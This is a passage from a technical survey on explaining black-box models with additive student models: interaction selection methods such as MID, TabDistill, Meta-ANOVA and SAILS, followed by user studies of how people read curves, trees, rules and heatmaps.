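| MID of order $m$ | Up to $m$ features each | Nothing | Hierarchical orthogonality |
| Functional ANOVA | All possible terms | Nothing | Hierarchical orthogonality |

At order one, MID therefore has the same objective as SAS without the penalty. MID limits how much a curve can wiggle through the number of points per curve instead of a penalty. If the inputs are independent, all three methods estimate the same main effects, apart from the smoothing in SAS.

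When inputs are correlated, allowing pairs can change MID's curves. In the six-input formula from the previous section, both a student without pairs and MID of order one give $x_5$ a non-flat curve, even though $x_5$ is not in the formula. At order two, the products have their own surfaces, so the curve for $x_5$ is flat. Adding pairs can therefore remove misleading curves as well as improve fidelity.

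### Fifty-five terms for a neural network

The worked example in the midr paper uses a standard test formula:

$$y=10\sin(\pi x_1x_2)+20(x_3-0.5)^2+10x_4+5x_5+\text{noise}.$$

The data have ten independent inputs between 0 and 1, five of which do not affect the output, and noise with a standard deviation of 1. Asashiba and colleagues trained a neural network with ten hidden units on 2,000 records. Its RMSE on 2,000 new records was 1.07. Noise alone would give an RMSE of about 1, and squared errors add, so the network differed from the noise-free formula by roughly 0.4.

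The MID student had ten curves and all 45 pairs. It left 0.12% of the variance in the network's predictions unexplained on the training records and 0.53% on the new records. The gap shows that the student partly overfitted the network's predictions. Asashiba and colleagues warn against relying on the training figure alone.

Even 0.53% is not negligible here. The formula's standard deviation is about 4.9, so the RMSE between the student and the network is about 0.36, nearly as large as that between the network and the formula. The student gives a good overall picture of the network, but it may be too imprecise to show where the network is wrong.

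The paper also reports running times for students that include every pair of features, measured on 10,000 records with 25 heights per curve and a five-by-five grid per pair.

| Features | Heights to estimate | Time with a standard solver |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 250 | 0.7 seconds |
| 8 | 900 | 5 seconds |
| 16 | 3,400 | 50 seconds |

A faster solver reduced the last of these times to 18 seconds, but it can't detect when the solution is not unique. With 46 continuous features, a student with every pair would have 27,025 heights, and the centring conditions would leave 17,664 of them free. The pneumonia data have only 14,199 records, so this student could match the teacher almost perfectly on those records and still be unreliable on new patients. Even with MID, the analyst therefore has to choose pairs for a table of that size.

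### Letting a foundation model choose

An analyst can also take the list of interactions from a stronger model. Jia and colleagues' method, TabDistill, does this with the tabular foundation model TabPFN-2 as the teacher. They used it to build the EBM described in the section on five real data sets, which ranked ahead of XGBoost.

For each record, an algorithm called SPEX hides various combinations of features from the teacher and measures how the prediction changes. It fits a formula with few terms to these changes and scores each interaction with the Faith-Banzhaf index. TabDistill then counts how often each interaction appears across the records' results and passes the most frequent ones to the EBM, which learns from the true labels.

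On 35 regression and 44 classification data sets, Jia and colleagues compared TabDistill with FAST and RuleFit, which takes interactions from the rules in a random forest. They ranked nine methods, including six variants of TabDistill that use other interaction scores. The table gives average ranks, where lower is better.

| Interactions allowed | TabDistill, regression | FAST, regression | TabDistill, classification | FAST, classification |
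|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.82 | 3.56 | 2.80 | 4.05 |
| 4 | 3.62 | 4.18 | 3.64 | 3.82 |
| 6 | 3.27 | 4.68 | 4.00 | 3.66 |
| 8 | 4.23 | 4.91 | 3.59 | 3.77 |

The ranks use average absolute error for regression and AUC for classification. TabDistill has its largest advantage when only one interaction is allowed, and FAST is slightly better for classification with five or six.

Ranks do not show how large the gains are. Jia and colleagues describe only one case in detail, predicting the prices of 1,538 used Fiat 500 cars. The average error there was 536 with TabDistill and 540 with FAST, a difference of less than 1%. All ten of FAST's interactions are pairs, while five of TabDistill's ten involve three or four features and are hard to draw, so FAST's list may well be better for someone reading plots.

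The data sets were also easy for this purpose. All had fewer than ten features, so there were at most 36 pairs to choose from. Nine features can be hidden in 512 combinations, and SPEX was allowed 500 queries. The results therefore don't show how well the method would choose among 1,035 pairs. SPEX also needs a lot of computation, even on small tables. Making 500 queries for each of 1,000 records would require 500,000 predictions from the foundation model, whereas FAST needs only the residuals.

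Jia and colleagues report accuracy on the labels, not fidelity to TabPFN-2. They also varied the number of samples used to select interactions. With 200 samples, 82% of the eight selected interactions matched those chosen with 500, and with 400 samples only 75% did. Predictive performance changed little, which suggests that different lists of interactions can work about equally well. An interaction's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence that the teacher does not use it.

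### Screening out interactions before the fit

Meta-ANOVA, which Choi, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-ANOVA*, introduced, tries to eliminate unnecessary interactions of any order before fitting a student. Its score for a set $u$ of features is

$$I(u)=E_{X_u}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{X_{-u}}(\partial_uF)\big],$$

where $\partial_uF$ is the derivative of the prediction with respect to every feature in $u$, and $X_{-u}$ stands for all the other features. A score of zero means that no larger interaction contains $u$.

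For $x_1+2x_1x_2$, the derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $1+2x_2$, which varies with $x_2$, so $x_1$ takes part in an interaction. The derivative with respect to both features is 2 everywhere, so the pair's score is zero and no triple needs to contain it. As in Hooker's search, a larger set becomes a candidate only if all its smaller subsets have passed. The student then represents each remaining term with a small neural network and minimises the squared difference from the black box.

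Screening saves a lot of time on the German credit data, which have 61 features after categories are converted into yes-or-no columns. A student with curves and all pairs has 1,891 terms and took 2,361 seconds to fit. Choi and colleagues report that screening reduced this to 58 terms and 204 seconds, including the time for screening. Another of their tables lists 61 curves and 136 pairs for the same data, so the exact number of terms is uncertain. The student's AUC was 0.778, compared with 0.787 for the black box.

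On California housing, screening hardly reduced the number of terms. At the usual threshold, all 28 pairs and all 56 triples passed, as did 20 sets of four features, the maximum that Choi and colleagues allowed. The XGBoost teacher had a mean squared error of 0.164 on standardised house values. The student's error was 0.224 with pairs, 0.200 with triples and 0.165 with sets of four. The student with sets of four nearly matches the teacher's accuracy, but only 36 of its 112 terms, the single-feature curves and the pairs, are easy to plot.

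Missing triples probably don't explain most of the pair model's extra error. In Bénard's experiment, curves and pairs accounted for about 99% of the variance in the predictions of another XGBoost model of these data. If this teacher is similar, leaving out terms with three or more features should raise the squared error by only about 0.01, not 0.06. The neural networks that represent the terms may be fitting them poorly.

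Choi and colleagues take the similar accuracies as evidence that the student approximates the black box closely, but their comparison with SHAP casts doubt on this. For one randomly chosen district, SHAP attributes +0.805 of the XGBoost prediction to average occupancy, the number of people per household, while the Meta-ANOVA student attributes 0.004 to it. Over all districts, occupancy is the fourth most important feature according to SHAP, but its importance in the student is practically zero. The two measures divide interactions differently, but that cannot explain why occupancy has almost no importance in the student.

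The scaling of the data is a likely cause. Choi and colleagues rescaled each feature to run from 0 to 1, and the occupancy values in their three example districts are 0.001, 0.003 and 0.004. A few extreme values seem to have compressed nearly all the others into a tiny part of the range. A tree can still split between such values, but a smooth neural network has difficulty distinguishing them. The screening also estimates derivatives over steps of 0.1, much wider than the differences between these districts. Comparing the student's predictions directly with the teacher's would have helped reveal such a problem.

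The screening score also has a weakness when features are correlated. It combines the values of $u$ from one record with the values of the other features from another, so for California it would again include houses in the sea.

### Drawing an interaction from local effects

SAILS (Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues, 2026) helps an analyst see the form of one chosen feature's interactions. It splits the feature's range into intervals. In each interval, it computes the same local effects as ALE, divides them by the interval's width, and fits an additive spline model that predicts the results from the other features.

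If the chosen feature has no interactions, its local effect at a given value is the same for every record. For $x_1+2x_1x_2$, the local effect of $x_1$ is $1+2x_2$, so the fitted curve for $x_2$ is the line $2x_2$ in every interval. Identical curves indicate an interaction that is linear in the chosen feature, and one plot is enough to show it. If the curves have the same shape but different heights, the interaction is a product of two single-feature functions. Otherwise, SAILS adds up the curves across the intervals to recover the interaction and draws one line for each interval.

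Heiß and colleagues applied this to an XGBoost model of hourly electricity consumption in Tetouan, Morocco, which had a test $R^2$ of 0.92. They chose to study solar radiation, which interacted with all six other features. None of these interactions was simple enough for a single curve. The plot for the hour of day shows higher daytime consumption when radiation is low, which fits the need for artificial light on overcast days.

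The spline models reproduced 96% of the variation in the local effects on average. This figure is for changes in the prediction as radiation changes, so it isn't comparable with MID's 99.5% for a whole model. It was also calculated on the records used for fitting. This is a serious limitation in the paper's simulations, where the corresponding figure was at least 99.9%. Each spline model there has about 50 coefficients and only about 53 records to fit (1,000 records split into 19 intervals), so a nearly perfect fit is almost inevitable. Heiß and colleagues acknowledge that such scores can't detect overfitting.

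The SAILS paper reports no running times. With 19 intervals, each feature of interest requires fitting 19 additive models, so analysing all 46 features of the pneumonia data would require 874. SAILS is more practical for examining a few features that an analyst already has reason to study.

### What one more pair is worth

In the midr paper's test formula, only $x_1$ and $x_2$ interact. We can calculate from the formula that ten single curves leave 7.5% of its variance unexplained, and that adding a surface for $x_1$ and $x_2$ explains all of the remainder. The other 44 pairs can describe only the network's mistakes or noise in the fit.

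| Student of the noise-free formula | Plots | Variance left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Ten curves | 10 | 7.5% |
| Ten curves and the pair $x_1$, $x_2$ | 11 | 0% |
| Ten curves and all 45 pairs | 55 | 0% |
| Five curves for the inputs in use and the pair $x_1$, $x_2$ | 6 | 0% |

Real models rarely have such a clear stopping point, but a few pairs can matter a great deal. In the Bikeshare student, pair terms closed about three quarters of the gap in squared error. An analyst can add pairs one at a time, refit the student after each addition, and note the number of plots and the share of variance still unexplained on new data. If the features are independent, each pair reduces that share by exactly its own part of the variance. Correlated pairs overlap in what they explain, so the benefit of adding one depends on which others are already in the student.

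A small unexplained share can still include an interaction that matters to a few people, as with the planted flaws in the stroke models. If a pair of features raises the log-odds of death by 1.0 for one patient in 200, and the variance of the model's log-odds is 1, the pair accounts for at most about 0.5% of that variance. A rule that keeps only pairs above 1% would drop it, so the analyst should also check the student's largest errors before settling on a list of pairs.

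## Fifty people reading curves, trees, rules and equations

A short list of plots is useful only if people can read them correctly. To test whether they can, Tan and colleagues gave 50 people different explanations of the same neural network, the large one trained on the Bikeshare data. The participants were doctoral students in scientific and technical fields, or college-educated people who had taken a machine-learning course. Each person saw only one explanation and answered questions about it.

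### Six explanations of one network

Tan and colleagues produced all six explanations by distillation. The table gives each explanation's RMSE against the true rentals, on the same scale as the network's error of 0.38.

| Explanation | What the reader saw | RMSE | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five curves | SAT curves for hour, temperature, year, season and working day | 1.07 | 12 |
| Larger tree | A decision tree of depth four with the same five features | 1.16 | 12 |
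| Two curves | SAT curves for hour and temperature | 1.14 | 7 |
| Small tree | A decision tree of depth two with hour and temperature | 1.30 | 7 |
| Equation | A linear equation with two features | 1.54 | 6 |
| Rules | Five if-then rules that can overlap | 1.47 | 6 |

The first stage of the study compared the five curves with the larger tree and had 24 people. The second compared the two curves with the small tree and had 14, and the third compared the equation with the rules and had 12. The paper reports only the total for each stage, but its percentages fit an even split between the two explanations. Tan and colleagues limited the larger tree to a depth of four because a deeper one would not have been readable on a letter-size page.

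Readers answered six questions. They had to name the most important variable, rank all the variables, describe how predicted demand depends on the hour, and list the variables with a positive relationship to demand. They also had to work out how the prediction changes at 11 o'clock when the temperature rises from 15 to 20. Finally, they were told that the data contained one error and asked where it might be, with "cannot find the error" as an acceptable answer. The paper gives no results for the question about positive relationships.

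### What the readers got right

| Result | Five curves | Larger tree | Two curves | Small tree | Equation | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked the top two features correctly | 75% | 58% | 100% | 86% | 83% | 0% |
| Ranked all five correctly | 45% | 0% | – | – | – | 0% |
| Described the daily peaks in demand | 75% | 0% | 57% | 0% | 0% | 67% |
| Computed the change in prediction | 33% | 25% | 14% | 100% | 83% | 0% |
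| Caught the data error | 33% | 8% | – | – | – | 0% |
| Mean time in minutes | 11.7 ± 5.8 | 17.5 ± 14.8 | 7.2 ± 3.2 | 6.2 ± 2.2 | 5.2 ± 3.1 | 14.9 ± 8.4 |

The curves had their clearest advantage in describing the effect of the hour. One reader of the five curves wrote of "increases in demand during two periods of commuting hours". None of the 12 readers of the larger tree found the two peaks. Seven described a single rise and fall over the day, and the other five thought that demand simply increased with the hour. This is probably because a tree spreads the effect of the hour over several branches, so readers have to piece it together from many leaves. Already knowing about rush hour may have helped some readers of the curves, but the readers of the tree presumably knew about it too, and none of them mentioned it.

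The data error made the plot show low demand in spring and high demand in winter, which is implausible for cycling. Four readers of the curves noticed this, compared with one reader of the larger tree.

Readers of curves did worst on the arithmetic question. All seven readers of the small tree computed the change in prediction correctly, compared with five of the six readers of the equation and only one of the seven readers of the two curves. A small tree has exact numbers in its leaves, and an equation needs only a multiplication, but a reader of a curve has to estimate two heights from the axis and subtract them. Printing the heights next to the curve might remove much of this disadvantage, but the study did not test this.

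The rules were difficult because several could apply to the same hour. Tan and colleagues could not find software that produces non-overlapping rules for predicting a number, so the poor results may not apply to better rule lists.

### How much twelve readers can show

With groups this small, some of the differences could easily be due to chance. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one if the two explanations were equally easy to read. That probability is about 0.0003 for the daily peaks, which nine readers of the five curves and no readers of the larger tree identified. It is about 0.005 for the arithmetic question in the second stage, where readers of the small tree did better than readers of the two curves. For the data error it is 0.32, so four readers against one is weak evidence that curves are better for finding errors.

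The difference in time is also uncertain. If the ± figures are standard deviations, the 95% confidence interval runs from the larger tree being about 4 minutes faster to the curves being about 16 minutes faster. The large spread for the tree suggests that a few very slow readers raised its average time.

Tan and colleagues conclude that curves scale up better than trees. Going from two features to five increased the mean time by about 60% for curves and, by the figures in the table, 182% for trees (the paper's text says 166%). But the tree also became two levels deeper, and the people with more features had an extra data error to look for. The two curves and the larger tree have almost the same RMSE, 1.14 and 1.16, but the readers of the curves took less than half as long. Part of this difference comes from easier questions, because those readers had fewer features to rank and no error to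 find.

The ranking result has a more basic problem because the "true" order depended on the explanations themselves. Tan and colleagues derived it from the size of the SAT curves and from Gini importance, which adds up how much each feature's splits improve a tree. Their order was hour, temperature, year, season and working day. The reported 45% of correct rankings probably means five out of 11, with one answer missing, since five out of 12 would be 42%.

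That order puts working day last, although working day ranked second in the ten-feature network from the first section once its interactions were included. Among readers of the larger tree, 42% put working day above season, which was the most common mistake. Their answer may have been closer to how the network works than the reference order was. If that was their only mistake, swapping working day and season in the reference order would have raised the tree's score from zero to 42%.

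### Reading a curve and understanding the network

All six people who saw the equation said that demand increases with the hour, and five computed the exact change for a warmer day. They read the equation correctly, but it doesn't show the two daily peaks in demand. The study graded the arithmetic against the explanation each person saw, so an answer marked correct could still be wrong about the network.

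The curves have the same problem, though it is less obvious. None of the six questions asked how the effect of the hour differs between working days and days off, which is the main thing a student model with single curves leaves out. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) presents an additive model with a separate hour curve for each type of day. Between 8 and 10 a.m., its prediction falls by 353 rentals on working days and rises by 134 on days off. If two thirds of the records are for working days, averaging the two curves gives a fall of about 190. Someone who read that average curve perfectly would expect demand to fall on a Saturday morning, when it rises.

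The reader who wrote about commuting hours was therefore right about the curve and about most days. One of the rules linked a peak to the type of day by predicting high demand at 5 p.m. on working days. The larger tree could also have represented this interaction, but its readers missed even the peaks. SAT with pair terms was not among the six explanations.

### Two curves or a heatmap

Few later studies have tested how people read shape functions, and the ones described here do not repeat the comparison with trees, rules and equations. But the 2026 paper with separate hour curves addresses the missing interaction. In its study, 25 people answered questions about the effect of the hour in a model of the bicycle data. Thirteen of them rated themselves advanced or expert in machine learning. Each person answered once using separate curves for different conditions and once using a main curve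 with heatmaps, the usual way to draw pair terms.

Participants answered 54% of the questions correctly with the separate curves and 34% with the heatmaps. These averages come from only two questions. When asked how long the prediction takes to fall by 50 rentals as the hour advances, 40% were right with the curves and 12% with the heatmaps. On the other question, the scores were 68% and 56%. Experts averaged 65% with the curves and 31% with the heatmaps, and did no better than the others with the heatmaps.

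The design favoured the curves in one respect, because participants answered five warm-up questions using curves from an artificial model but had no warm-up with heatmaps. They always saw the heatmaps second, when they may have been more tired, though by then they also knew the bicycle data better. Still, the difficulty with heatmaps fits a smaller observation in *FINCH* (2025), which presents a tool for displaying interactions. Its test users, all experienced in machine learning, quickly understood the view of one feature but struggled most with the display of interactions.

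Separate curves are less accurate than pair terms. A model with at most two curves per feature has an RMSE of 73.7 bicycles, compared with 54.8 for a model with pair terms and 100.2 for one with a single curve per feature. Allowing eight curves per feature reduces the error to 56.7, but according to the paper, eight are too many to read at a glance.

Participants also felt more confident with the separate curves, but confidence is weaker evidence than correct answers. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), an audit based on 3,735 interactions between 37 people and Shapley explanations, reports inflated confidence even though many participants knew machine learning well.

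### Jagged curves and shallow insights

The shape of a curve affects how hard it is to read. Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, had 57 people rate the mental effort required by 144 curves from additive models, on a scale from 1 to 9. The number of kinks, meaning local peaks and troughs, explained 86.4% of the variation in the average ratings through the formula

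$$\text{effort}=1.724+1.377\,\ln(1+\text{kinks}).$$

An hour curve with two peaks and two troughs would get a rating of 3.9, and a straight line 1.7. Three kinds of additive model produced curves with 4, 6 and 50 kinks for the same feature, which gives ratings of 3.9, 4.4 and 7.1. Jagged curves from trees may therefore take more effort to read than smooth splines, even when both predict equally well. But low effort is not a sign of a good explanation, as the linear equation in Tan and colleagues' study shows.

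The ratings come from people who were good at reading graphs. Kruschel and colleagues recruited 83 people and excluded the 26 who made any mistake on five questions about line graphs. The rest rated single plots without labels or context, so the results don't show how much effort it takes to understand a model by combining a dozen curves.

In *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025), Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues asked 108 people with management experience to draw five insights for a bicycle-rental company from the plots of a whole EBM. About half of the participants received a model chosen to suit their own ratings of earlier plots, and the rest received one chosen at random. All the models predicted about equally well, and each had at least one pair term.

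The 53 people in the first group ended up with 44 different versions, but their insights were no better than the other group's. The insights averaged 1.82 in the first group and 1.88 in the other, on a scale from 0 to 6 that rewarded specific statements, business context and combinations of variables. Both groups rated the plots very useful, at about 6 out of 7. Rosenberger and colleagues note that most of the insights only described the plots, so the task may not have measured whether people understood the relationships behind them.

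### Questions that a curve cannot answer

*Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) tests overinterpretation more directly. The study used a neural network with six features and the FICO credit data, presented as applications for a higher credit-card limit. Some participants saw response curves for a single applicant, which show how the network's prediction changes when one feature varies and the others stay fixed.

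In interviews, all nine participants judged a feature's importance from the slope or shape of its curve, although these curves alone do not show how important a feature is. All nine also assumed that the trends would hold for other applicants, which is correct for an additive model but not for a network with interactions.

An online experiment with 316 people then included questions that the explanation could not answer, for which the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation". People who saw only the curves and a brief description recognised 16.4% of these questions, compared with 28.7% for people who saw importance scores instead. The people who saw curves were right about three quarters of the time on questions that the curves could answer, so they could read the curves but often did not recognise when the curves could not answer a question.

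Xuan and colleagues also tested a chatbot that explained why a curve could not answer a question and then showed an explanation that could. People who had practised with it recognised 60.6% of the unanswerable questions about curves in a later test without it, compared with 34.3% for people whose chatbot only explained the curve's limits. The full version also improved accuracy on the answerable questions by 13 percentage points, so people had not simply learned to choose "cannot tell" more often.

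Most of these participants had little experience with AI, unlike those in Tan and colleagues' study, and they saw curves for one applicant rather than for a whole data set. The same kind of question would still be a useful test for readers of an additive student. Researchers could ask them how the network's prediction changes between 8 and 10 a.m. on a Saturday. For anyone who has only the five single curves, the correct answer would be "cannot tell".
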